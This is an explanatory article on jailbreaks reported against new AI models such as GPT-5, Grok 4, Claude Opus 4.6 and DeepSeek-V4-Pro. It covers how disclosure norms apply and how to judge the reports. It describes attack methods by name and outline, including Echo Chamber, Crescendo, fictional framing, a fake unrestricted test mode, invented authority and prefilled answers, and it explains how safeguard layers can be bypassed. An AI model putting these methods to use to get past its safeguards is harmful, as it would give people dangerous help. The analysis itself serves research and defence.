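# Weaknesses reported in new flagship AI models soon after release, and how researchers disclose them

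## Weaknesses in language models and the rules for disclosing software flaws

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their models as chatbots, coding assistants and parts of other products, and use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks and other harms. A jailbreak, also called a bypass, is a way of prompting a model to do what the safeguards are meant to prevent. Outsiders have found jailbreaks since the chatbot boom began in late 2022, and new flagship models quickly draw their attention.

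A company typically releases a model and describes its safeguards. Within hours or days, someone outside the company claims a jailbreak, the company disputes the claim or plays it down, and sometimes a fix follows. Claude Fable 5, a flagship model from Anthropic, went through all these steps in about three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, the US government restricted it on 12 June after learning of a bypass that Amazon researchers had found, and the model returned on 1 July with a new filter against the reported technique. Other reports lead to no visible change. In spring 2026, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic that a few plain sentences could get Claude past its guardrails. The loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New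 York Times article. Closing it might have hindered hackers, but also companies that use Claude to test their own networks.

### The layers between a request and an answer

Anthropic says it protects Fable 5 with access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Other large developers use much the same safeguards.

Developers first control who may use each model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Developers can also ban accounts. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, then check users' requests and the model's answers and block those they rate as dangerous. In refusal training, the developer shows the model thousands of requests it should turn down so that it learns to recognise similar ones, but this works only in part. Finally, developers monitor past use for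 patterns of misuse. This is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, as The Spokesman-Review reports.

Anthropic deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. It annoys users, but it also means that a jailbreak can get past the classifier and unlock only a routine task that the developer had blocked out of caution.

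Getting past one layer is therefore a smaller feat than a screenshot may suggest. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that a prompt that gets a model to drop a conversational refusal has not defeated the separate classifier. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." The point is fair but limited, because monitoring starts only after the answer has reached the user, and a ban the next day comes too late to stop somebody who needs a single answer. Developers also have to watch an enormous volume of traffic, and they are wary of shutting out legitimate customers.

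An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, loses most of the layers of protection. The developer cannot ban accounts or monitor traffic, and whoever runs the model can leave out the classifier. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but freely available tools can now remove it with little effort.

### Four things that go by the name of vulnerability

Press reports use the word "vulnerability" for at least four different weaknesses, and they call for different responses.

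*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from the industry consortium MLCommons, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get around safeguards and draw out what the system would normally refuse. The person typing the prompt is the attacker. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, an e-mail or a document, and a model that reads it for the user carries them out, so the user is usually the victim. A model that can send e-mail or move files can do more damage than one that only writes replies.

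A leaked system prompt is less serious, because the leak does not by itself unblock anything dangerous. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and people regularly get models to reveal it. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not consider such leaks a cybersecurity risk, though a company that keeps its prompts secret may disagree.

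The established definition of a vulnerability fits ordinary software flaws in the login page, the database or the code libraries around the model. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws) counts a weakness as a vulnerability if somebody can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A jailbreak often harms none of these. The model produces an answer its developer did not want, but no data leaks and nothing breaks down. For this reason, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Companies' reporting rules list several of these weaknesses together. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies, counted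 14 mentions of prompt injection and 11 of jailbreaks.

The claims made about OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, mostly concern jailbreaks. So does the dispute over what Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, posted about Fable 5.

### Narrow jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and capability gain

Jailbreaks differ in how many restricted requests they work on and in how much they help an attacker. Suppose a cinema runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a film. A phrasing that gets it to reveal the ending of one particular film is a narrow jailbreak. If the same opening paragraph works for every film on the programme, the jailbreak is universal. Security researchers use the terms "capability gain" and "uplift" for what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A customer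 who gets the chatbot to reveal an ending gains nothing if the plot has been in an encyclopaedia for years, but gains more if the film opens next month.

Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak differ, so the term can refer to techniques of quite different reach. Anthropic uses it for a jailbreak that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, so a technique that worked for all of offensive hacking but not for biology would qualify. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, bases the term on whether the same added text works across many different requests, "even in potentially unrelated domains".

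Capability gain changes over time because it is measured against what attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model able to find the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, would have given attackers a large capability gain. The same behaviour today gives them none, since every scanner detects the flaw.

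Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect a serious attacker to need many answers. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that somebody trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon with a model's help would need dozens of answers over weeks, if not months. A jailbreak that works for only one question would not be enough for such a person. The argument is weaker when one answer can do the damage, such as a working attack on a very common program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are dangerous too. Both have themselves reported jailbreaks or tested models for developers.

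The difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak seems to vary a lot. CNAS cites a January 2026 result in which testers found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one in Anthropic's defences, after more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system with permission, to test it) and 198,000 attempts. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. These results can't be used to rank the companies, because the systems and testers differed and attack methods had improved between the tests.

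### Disclosure in software security

People who find flaws in ordinary software have argued for decades over whom to tell and when. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, which warns users and puts pressure on the vendor but also alerts attackers before a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has brokered such arrangements since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe coordinated disclosure as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors.

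The compromise was weak because it let the vendor set the pace. Researchers at Google worked on those terms for more than a decade before they joined Project Zero, the company's team for finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2019) recounts that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Such delays matter because attackers regularly find the same flaws. Google (2015) warned that advanced attackers often already know of a flaw in an important product by the time Google's researchers report it.

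Project Zero responded by giving vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor ships a fix in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. If not, the team publishes them on day 90, or up to 14 days later if the vendor commits to shipping a fix by then. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of them in time. These are the team's own figures and there is no control group, but compared with the earlier decade they are decent evidence that deadlines work.

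The 90-day deadline is a convention. Yahoo also chose 90 days, while ZDI, another programme that handles flaw reports, chose 120. Google allows seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The rules are still changing. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, announced a trial in which the team discloses within about a week that a report exists but withholds the details. For reports made from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will replace the company's 90-day deadline with 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. That policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, and does not generally apply to jailbreaks that outsiders report to Anthropic.

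Project Zero also answers the objection that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This argument does not apply well to language models, because the text of a working jailbreak may be the whole attack, and using it may take no more skill than pasting it into a chat window.

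Bug bounties and severity scores also developed around disclosure. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope, which gives them a reason to go to the vendor rather than a criminal buyer. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of catalogued flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit them and how much harm follows. A company with hundreds of open reports can use the scores to decide what to fix first. Some AI developers now run bounties for jailbreaks, on terms that researchers dispute. Anthropic cited CVSS when it called for a common severity scale for jailbreaks, and it published a draft scale in July 2026.

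### Patching a bug and patching a jailbreak

These disclosure rules assume that a flaw is specific and can be removed. A programmer finds and rewrites the faulty lines, and the researcher who reported the flaw tries the old attack on the new version. The first patch is sometimes incomplete, as Project Zero has seen more than once, but the researcher can usually show that the flaw remains.

A jailbreak cannbe traced to no single faulty line of code. Cattell and colleagues point out that a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited states, and that a remedy may mean retraining it or changing its design. They compare it to a spam filter. Some missed e-mails are expected, so a vendor learns almost nothing from one, but an easy way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Outsiders also have trouble checking the remedy. Most models run on the developer's servers, users often cannot tell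 which version they are using, and outsiders cannot reproduce the original problem after a change.

CNAS attributes the difficulty to machine learning itself. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse, and no set of examples can settle this for every possible wording. Researchers in Italy got past the controls of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in verse, and one of the researchers told the New York Times that many other styles would also work. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance.

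Sources disagree on how much a developer can do quickly. Google has said that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both may be right, because a developer can sometimes block a known family of wordings quickly, but doing so does not stop the families that nobody has reported yet.

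Researchers report the measurements as rates for the same reason. Maple and colleagues put harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers when the requests were inside jailbreaks. They may have been robust, failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. Errors in the automatic scoring may also explain the drop.

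A low success rate can also be misleading. If a wording works on 5 percent of attempts, someone who tries it 50 times has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody closes the account first. Checking a fix also takes repeated trials. A tester who repeats the old wording 300 times without success can say with 95 percent confidence that it now works less than about once in a hundred tries, but the result doesn't show whether other wordings work.

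## GPT-5, August 2025: security companies report within a day

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day two security companies, NeuralTrust and SPLX, published reports on how they had got past its safeguards. A third, Tenable, got past them within 24 hours of the release and published its report on 11 August. The press mostly covered these reports as one story, although NeuralTrust had tested a single request by hand and SPLX had run more than a thousand attack scenarios.

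GPT-5 is several models under one name. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a fast model that answers most questions (gpt-5-main), a slower one that reasons before it answers (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to help or to refuse, and found that this worked poorly when users hid their intent. For GPT-5 it used a method it calls "safe completions", which focuses on the safety of the answer itself, so that the model can respond to a borderline question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. NeuralTrust and Tenable both hid their intent when they attacked GPT-5.

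### What each company tested

NeuralTrust, a Barcelona company, used its own technique, Echo Chamber. The attacker never openly asks for anything forbidden, but leads the model through harmless-looking messages in which it keeps building on its own earlier answers. Jordà (2025), in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*, combined this with a fictional story and obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail from a model called gpt-5-chat. OpenAI does not use that name in the system card, but it most likely refers to the fast model. NeuralTrust tried one objective by hand and recorded one "successful instance". Jordà does not say how many conversations failed first. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise* quotes NeuralTrust as speaking of "controlled trials", which overstates how rigorous this test was.

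Tenable (2025) got a full recipe for the same device in four questions, using an implementation of Crescendo, a technique in which the questions start out harmless and become more specific. Tenable published screenshots of one conversation and, like NeuralTrust, did not say how many attempts it made. It refers to the model only as GPT-5 or ChatGPT-5, so it is unclear whether the fast or the reasoning model answered.

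SPLX, a startup that sells security testing for AI systems, was the only one of the three to compare GPT-5 with an older model. For *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), SPLX ran its scenarios on GPT-5 and on GPT-4o, the predecessor of the fast model. It tested each with no system prompt, with a basic one, and with a "hardened" one from its own prompt-hardening product. The scores run up to 100, and higher is better. "Security" covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and access to sensitive data, and "safety" covers harmful content and potential for misuse.

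| Configuration | GPT-5 overall | GPT-4o overall | GPT-5 security | GPT-4o security | GPT-5 safety | GPT-4o safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 11 | 29 | 2.26 | 81.95 | 13.57 | 20.06 |
| Basic system prompt | 57 | 81 | 43.27 | 52.37 | 57.15 | 94.54 |
| Hardened prompt | 55 | 97 | 55.40 | 94.40 | 51.57 | 97.62 |

SPLX concluded that the bare GPT-5 was "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box." It found GPT-4o more robust, especially after hardening, when GPT-4o scored 97 and GPT-5 scored 55.

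Several of these numbers are hard to interpret. The hardened prompt raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its "business alignment" score (staying on topic, not promoting competitors) by 24, and lowered its safety score by 6, yet the overall score fell from 57 to 55. A plain average of the four category scores would have risen from about 61 to about 69, so SPLX must weight the categories unequally, but it doesn't say how. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o's security score drops from 82 to 52 with a basic prompt, then rises to 94 with a hardened one. SPLX describes the basic prompt in one place as a minimal, generic set of safety instructions and in another as OpenAI's own, and these could be quite different texts.

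Without a system prompt, GPT-5 scored 1.74 for business alignment and GPT-4o scored 0. These scores mostly reflect the missing prompt, because a model can hardly refuse requests outside a business it hasn't been told about. The very low safety score is more informative, because a developer who connects to the model directly and writes no system prompt gets something like this configuration, though people who use the ChatGPT website do not.

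### OpenAI's tests of the same model

OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5 much more favorably. According to the card, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking the model before release. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) quotes the card as giving 9,000 hours, but the card now gives 5,000, and an OpenAI spokesperson gave the trade publication SC Media about the same figure. OpenAI has edited the card since the release, which may explain the difference.

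Most of the 5,000 hours were spent testing gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI describes the campaigns as an assessment of that model, and Microsoft's red team, which ran almost a million adversarial conversations, also reported on it. NeuralTrust probably attacked the fast model, in which case its result does not contradict the findings from those 5,000 hours.

OpenAI tested both models on StrongReject, an academic benchmark that places harmful requests inside known jailbreaks. On prompts about violence, its automatic graders rated 99.9 percent of gpt-5-thinking's answers as not unsafe, compared with 94.8 percent for gpt-5-main, the faster model, and 95.5 percent for GPT-4o. On these prompts, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers dozens of times as often as gpt-5-thinking, and about as often as GPT-4o. Readers of the system card on release day could have expected a patient attacker to get past gpt-5-main's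 safeguards fairly soon.

A system prompt can only protect a model that gives it priority over what the user types. In the card, OpenAI also reported tests of this, noted "regressions in performance for gpt-5-main", and promised a fix. SPLX does not specify whether it tested this fast model. If it did, the weakness could explain part of the gap between hardened GPT-5 and hardened GPT-4o, and SPLX's result would roughly confirm from outside a problem OpenAI had already admitted.

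Neither set of scores refutes the other, because the two companies tested different attacks. SPLX chose its own, while OpenAI used published ones, which developers have had time to train against. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that OpenAI and Microsoft, the companies behind the official tests, had probably chosen narrow ones with little bearing on business use. He has a point about StrongReject, which is a poor guide to how a customer-service bot with a long system prompt will behave. His criticism is less fair to Microsoft's red-teaming, which found that gpt-5-thinking strongly resisted generic jailbreaks in a single message, and that tailored attacks over several messages "may occasionally succeed" but took a high degree of effort. Tenable's four questions suggest much less effort, unless many failed conversations came before them or the router had passed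 the questions to the fast model.

GPT-5's strongest safeguards also don't cover questions about Molotov cocktails. OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor for gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version that first checks whether a conversation concerns biology and, if it does, has a second model judge whether the answer is safe to show. NeuralTrust and Tenable therefore tested only the model's safety training, and their success is weak evidence that someone could get help with a biological weapon.

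### Whether OpenAI knew, and what it changed

None of the three companies mentions telling OpenAI before publishing, and CyberScoop, SecurityWeek and SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method* don't mention any advance notice either. The companies may have written to OpenAI privately, but NeuralTrust and SPLX published so soon that they could have given at most a day's notice. Tenable could have given up to three days more. All three published very early by the 90-day convention for ordinary software flaws.

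Jordà removed the dangerous part of the model's answer from the post but left in the user's messages. The removed recipe is easy to find anyway, and the messages still show the method, which might work on a more dangerous topic.

OpenAI replied in general terms. Asked about the SPLX findings, a spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject and was "continually improving safeguards". SC Media received nearly the same statement. OpenAI neither disputed the jailbreaks nor said it would fix them. Tenable writes that OpenAI "is implementing fixes", but describes these as a response to a variety of complaints about GPT-5, including false answers as well as jailbreaks. OpenAI had promised to fix gpt-5-main's handling of system prompts on release day, before any of the reports.

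The public accounts of the case include no announcement of a fix for these jailbreaks and no later test by any of the three companies of whether they still worked. OpenAI may have blocked them within a week or left them alone. The system card describes the company's bug bounty and its procedure for responding quickly to new flaws as part of its protection against biological misuse, so OpenAI may not have treated a recipe for a petrol bomb as urgent.

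### Grok 4 before, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 after

NeuralTrust had run similar tests a month earlier on Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025. SecurityWeek covered the result in *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes manual tests between 9 and 11 July that combined Echo Chamber with Crescendo. The testers used the model without a system prompt and counted an attempt as successful if it produced step-by-step harmful instructions that matched the objective. They reported success rates of 67 percent for a Molotov cocktail, 50 percent for methamphetamine and 30 percent for a toxin.

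NeuralTrust reported more here than it did for GPT-5, but it left out the number of attempts. If 67 percent means 2 successes in 3 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval). With 20 successes in 30 attempts, the range would be about 47 to 83 percent. Pignati also compares Grok 4's 30 to 67 percent with a rate of 10 percent for GPT-4o. The table marks the GPT-4o figure as "hardened", so only that model had added protection. SC Media's *New Grok-4 AI immediately jailbroken* repeated the percentages from an article by Hackread, which had taken them from NeuralTrust.

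In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a safety company in Seoul, claimed much shorter times. Its press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), announced that the company had got past the safeguards of Anthropic's newest model half an hour after release and obtained instructions concerning sarin, anthrax and smallpox. AIM added that it had recently needed less than five minutes for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the Opus claim is true, it is far more serious than obtaining a recipe for a petrol bomb. But AIM does not say how many attempts it made, who judged the answers, whether anyone with the relevant training checked that the instructions were correct, or whether it had told Anthropic or Google. For Gemini 3 Pro, the only output it describes is a satirical presentation about the model's own failure.

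AIM also offers an explanation in its press release. It says Anthropic's documentation shows that the model's refusal rate for questions about AI safety research fell from about 60 percent to 14 percent in Opus 4.6, and that this "created a near-universal jailbreak vector". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a section on refusals to assist with AI safety research, but AIM cites no page or test for the two percentages, and they remain unconfirmed.

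Even if the figures are right, they do not support AIM's conclusion. Anthropic placed that section in its assessment of the model's alignment, among tests for behaviours such as taking part in junk science. Its tests of harmful requests are in a separate chapter on safeguards. A model can become more willing to help safety researchers and still refuse to discuss nerve agents. To show that this willingness led the model to answer weapons questions, AIM would have had to ask Opus 4.6 and its predecessor the same questions, with and without the pretence of safety research. The press release does not describe such a comparison.

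### Why the time to a first success says little

The time to a first success depends heavily on how often the testers try, so the reported times of two days, one day, thirty minutes and five minutes don't necessarily show a trend. SecurityWeek drew attention to the drop from two days for Grok 4 to 24 hours for GPT-5.

If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, testers have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Their chance passes one half at the 35th attempt. A small team could therefore find and announce a jailbreak within a morning, even in a model that resists 98 percent of attacks, which most people would call fairly robust.

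If a model is ten times as resistant, each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 18 percent after 100 attempts and 86 percent after 1,000, which a script can make in an afternoon. A company using a script on the more resistant model would have about the same chance of making headlines as a company with a few people testing the weaker one.

Real attempts are not independent, which tends to help the attacker. NeuralTrust's testers noticed that their first openings on Grok 4 were too direct and made them milder. The company had also published Echo Chamber in June 2025, so by August it could adapt a technique that had worked on one model to the next. A short time between release and report may therefore reflect good preparation by the testers.

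A developer can also limit the number of attempts. Before GPT-5's release, testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts to get answers about biological weapons from gpt-5-thinking and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, a rate of 0.98 percent. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one succeeding. But OpenAI reports that its system blocked these testers on average every four messages, and that its monitor would have stopped nearly all of the successful answers it reviewed. An attacker who loses his account after a few attempts cannot go on to make 100. A report that gives only the time to the first success also omits this part of the defence.

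### What a report should state

To judge a report of this kind, a reader needs to know:

- How many attempts the testers made, including the failures, and how many hours they spent. In one of OpenAI's campaigns, 19 biologists reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours, or one for every 8.2 hours of work. That figure can be compared with the next model's. "Within a day" cannot.
- Which model they attacked and in what configuration: through the public website or a direct connection, with which system prompt, and with or without a classifier running. For GPT-5, the choice between the fast and the reasoning model alone could change the result by a large factor.
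- Who decided that an attempt had succeeded, and by what rule. Most of the biologists' 46 reports included some forbidden content, but OpenAI considered only 3 of them specific and actionable enough to be of practical use for a weapon. OpenAI was grading its own product here, and an outside judge would have been better, but the example shows how much depends on the rule.
- What the answer adds to a search engine or an older model. SecurityWeek calls the Molotov cocktail a common test for jailbreaks. It is convenient because models normally refuse to explain it and researchers can write about it without doing much harm. For the same reason, a successful answer gives an attacker almost no capability gain.
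- Whether the developer knew beforehand, what it replied, and whether anyone repeated the test after a fix.

SPLX comes closest to this standard, with a large set of scenarios, three configurations and an older model for comparison, but it does not name the judge or the exact model. NeuralTrust names the model in its GPT-5 report and admits that its results are qualitative. AIM's press release meets none of these requirements.

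### Reports as marketing

All four companies sell protection against the problems they report. SPLX ends its report by offering a free test. Tenable calls its product "vitally important", and Jordà recommends red-teaming and an "AI gateway", both of which NeuralTrust sells. AIM, which sells automated red-teaming and guardrails, lists OpenAI among its partners and clients, and the two models in its press release come from OpenAI's competitors. Such a company benefits from publishing early and reporting an alarming number, and loses little if the number later proves less meaningful than it seemed. It has no reason to publish tests in which a new model did well, so readers mostly see the successful attacks.

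Other people then reuse the figures without their conditions. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI's GPT-5* turned SPLX's overall scores into failure rates of 89, 43 and 45 percent, and described NeuralTrust's technique as inserting malicious training data, which is a different attack. OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records NeuralTrust's demonstration in an AI-written summary. United Nations University took SPLX's scores of 97 and 55 as a sign that better reasoning can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well people can control it. One company's scores for two models are weak evidence for that, and OpenAI's own results for GPT-5 suggest the opposite, because the reasoning model resisted known jailbreaks far better than the fast one.

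The commercial motive does not make the findings false. Tenable's screenshots show a real conversation, and OpenAI did not deny any of the jailbreaks. SPLX even reported that GPT-5 scored slightly lower overall with SPLX's hardened prompt than with the basic one, which hurts its sales pitch. OpenAI also stood to gain at least as much from a favourable system card as SPLX did from a table of low scores for GPT-5.

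Security companies published quickly, and according to Tenable, other researchers and ordinary users documented jailbreaks in the same few days. OpenAI's system card refers to a full report by METR, a research nonprofit, but that report covered the dangers of a model acting on its own. Government institutes in the US and Britain had tested the safeguards before release, and the card summarises the British findings. A day after the release, researchers from RSAC Labs and George Mason University published a study of attacks on AI agents. As CyberScoop notes, they had tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5 because academic work takes months. Meanwhile, businesses were already deciding whether to switch to GPT-5.

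The reports showed that a short conversation could get GPT-5 to give an answer its developer had meant to prevent. They did not contain enough evidence to establish how often this happens or whether GPT-5 was less safe than GPT-4o. A business that wanted to know either in August 2025 would have had to test the exact model and system prompt it planned to use.

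## DeepSeek-V4-Pro, spring 2026: an old jailbreak works on a new open-weight model

None of the companies that got past GPT-5 in August 2025 reported checking later whether their attacks still worked. In late April 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, released a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested it with a jailbreak that had been written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported on 11 May that the jailbreak, unchanged, got past V4-Pro's safeguards.

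### What FAR.AI tested

The testers sent V4-Pro requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism-related activities. They used DeepSeek's official API, which lets programmers send requests to a model on the company's servers. The model refused every time they asked openly. They then tried three attacks that they thought someone with little skill could carry out.

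| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for V3.2, which pretends the model is in an unrestricted test mode | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
| Invented identity with special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Text placed at the start of the model's own answer ("prefill") | 99.6% | 150 minutes | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the answer |

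Success rates were 98 to 100 percent in every domain. The times appear to be FAR.AI's own estimates. A novice might need longer to develop the second and third attacks, but anyone can copy the first.

Struppek and colleagues do not give the number of requests. If the 99.6 percent rate pools all attempts, they made at least 223, and one failure in 250 would produce that rate exactly. The test was therefore probably much larger than NeuralTrust's single successful conversation with GPT-5.

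They also do not explain how they decided whether an answer was a success. Two months later, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) described FAR.AI's detailed procedure for a different set of models. Three automatic graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained, and an answer had to pass all three. On 600 answers that FAR.AI's staff had labelled by hand, the graders wrongly passed 2.3 percent of the failed attacks and missed 23.6 percent of the successful ones. Graders that strict would rarely report a 100 percent success rate, so FAR.AI probably used a looser rule in May, unless V4-Pro's answers were unusually explicit.

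Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, which limits their use to an attacker. FAR.AI found that V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI also used a jailbroken V4-Pro to draft harmful test requests and write sample answers for their scoring rubrics. They did not check the accuracy of the answers they scored, so this is only indirect evidence that a jailbroken V4-Pro gives correct instructions.

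### Why an old jailbreak is worth trying again

An exact copy of the old jailbreak worked every time on V4-Pro. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers block the ones that circulate widely. The researchers rewrite the jailbreaks they collect for that reason. A developer may never have seen the weakness that a new jailbreak exposes, but DeepSeek could have found this one on social media and tried it on V4-Pro before the release. It either did not do so or released the model despite the result.

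FAR.AI's conclusion that the known vulnerability "remains completely unpatched" is a fair description of the result, but it does not explain the cause. DeepSeek may have reused safety training that had the same gap, or the jailbreak's wording may exploit a weakness that many companies' models share. Testing the same text on other companies' models would help settle this, but FAR.AI reports no such comparison.

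Earlier tests make it more likely that the problem at DeepSeek is long-standing. On 31 January 2025, days after the company released its R1 model, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that R1 had failed to block any of 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. Fortune covered the result two days later in Dyos (2025), *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The technology website Tech Jack Solutions points out that the 100% figure describes one set of 50 prompts and not every DeepSeek model. Even for R1, 50 failures out of 50 are statistically compatible with the model blocking up to about 6 percent of such requests.

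Other testers got different numbers because they made different requests. According to Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models*, the security company Enkrypt AI got harmful content from R1 in 45 percent of its tests. Palo Alto Networks got past the safeguards with three published techniques, but it tested a distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. In its text, reposted by NCNONLINE as *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, the company only assumed that the version on DeepSeek's website would respond the same way.

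The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made a more useful comparison later in 2025. It tried public jailbreaks on downloaded copies of R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the DeepSeek models complied in 95 to 100 percent of tests, and US models in 5 to 12 percent. The US models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If CAISI also tried the jailbreaks on gpt-oss, publishing the weights does not by itself make a model this easy to jailbreak.

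Outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek keeps a list of old jailbreaks and runs them on each new model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted in December 2025 that the company had published no safety tests for V3.2, though it may have run some privately. Chinese developers commonly publish no safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for 3.6 percent of them, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

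Software engineers handle the same problem with regression tests, which check every new version for bugs they have already fixed. FAR.AI did something similar when it ran the same collection of attacks on two successive xAI models. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5 when an expert chose the combinations. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. Testers who had tried only new attacks on Grok 4.5 would not have learned that it had improved in biology but not in the other domains.

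A failed retest is more informative than a passed one, since a model can pass if its developer has blocked only the exact old text. Testers therefore also need to try variations.

### What DeepSeek could still fix

The testers attacked the official API, which DeepSeek controls. The company could put a classifier in front of the model there, or stop customers from writing the start of its answers. FAR.AI stresses that nobody can patch an open-weight model after its release, but this is true only of downloaded copies. DeepSeek has fixed a jailbreak before. In early 2025 the security company Wallarm told DeepSeek about one that revealed its chatbot's system prompt. DeepSeek fixed the problem, according to Dark Reading's *DeepSeek Jailbreak Reveals Its Entire System Prompt*, and Wallarm withheld the details in case the method worked on other companies' models.

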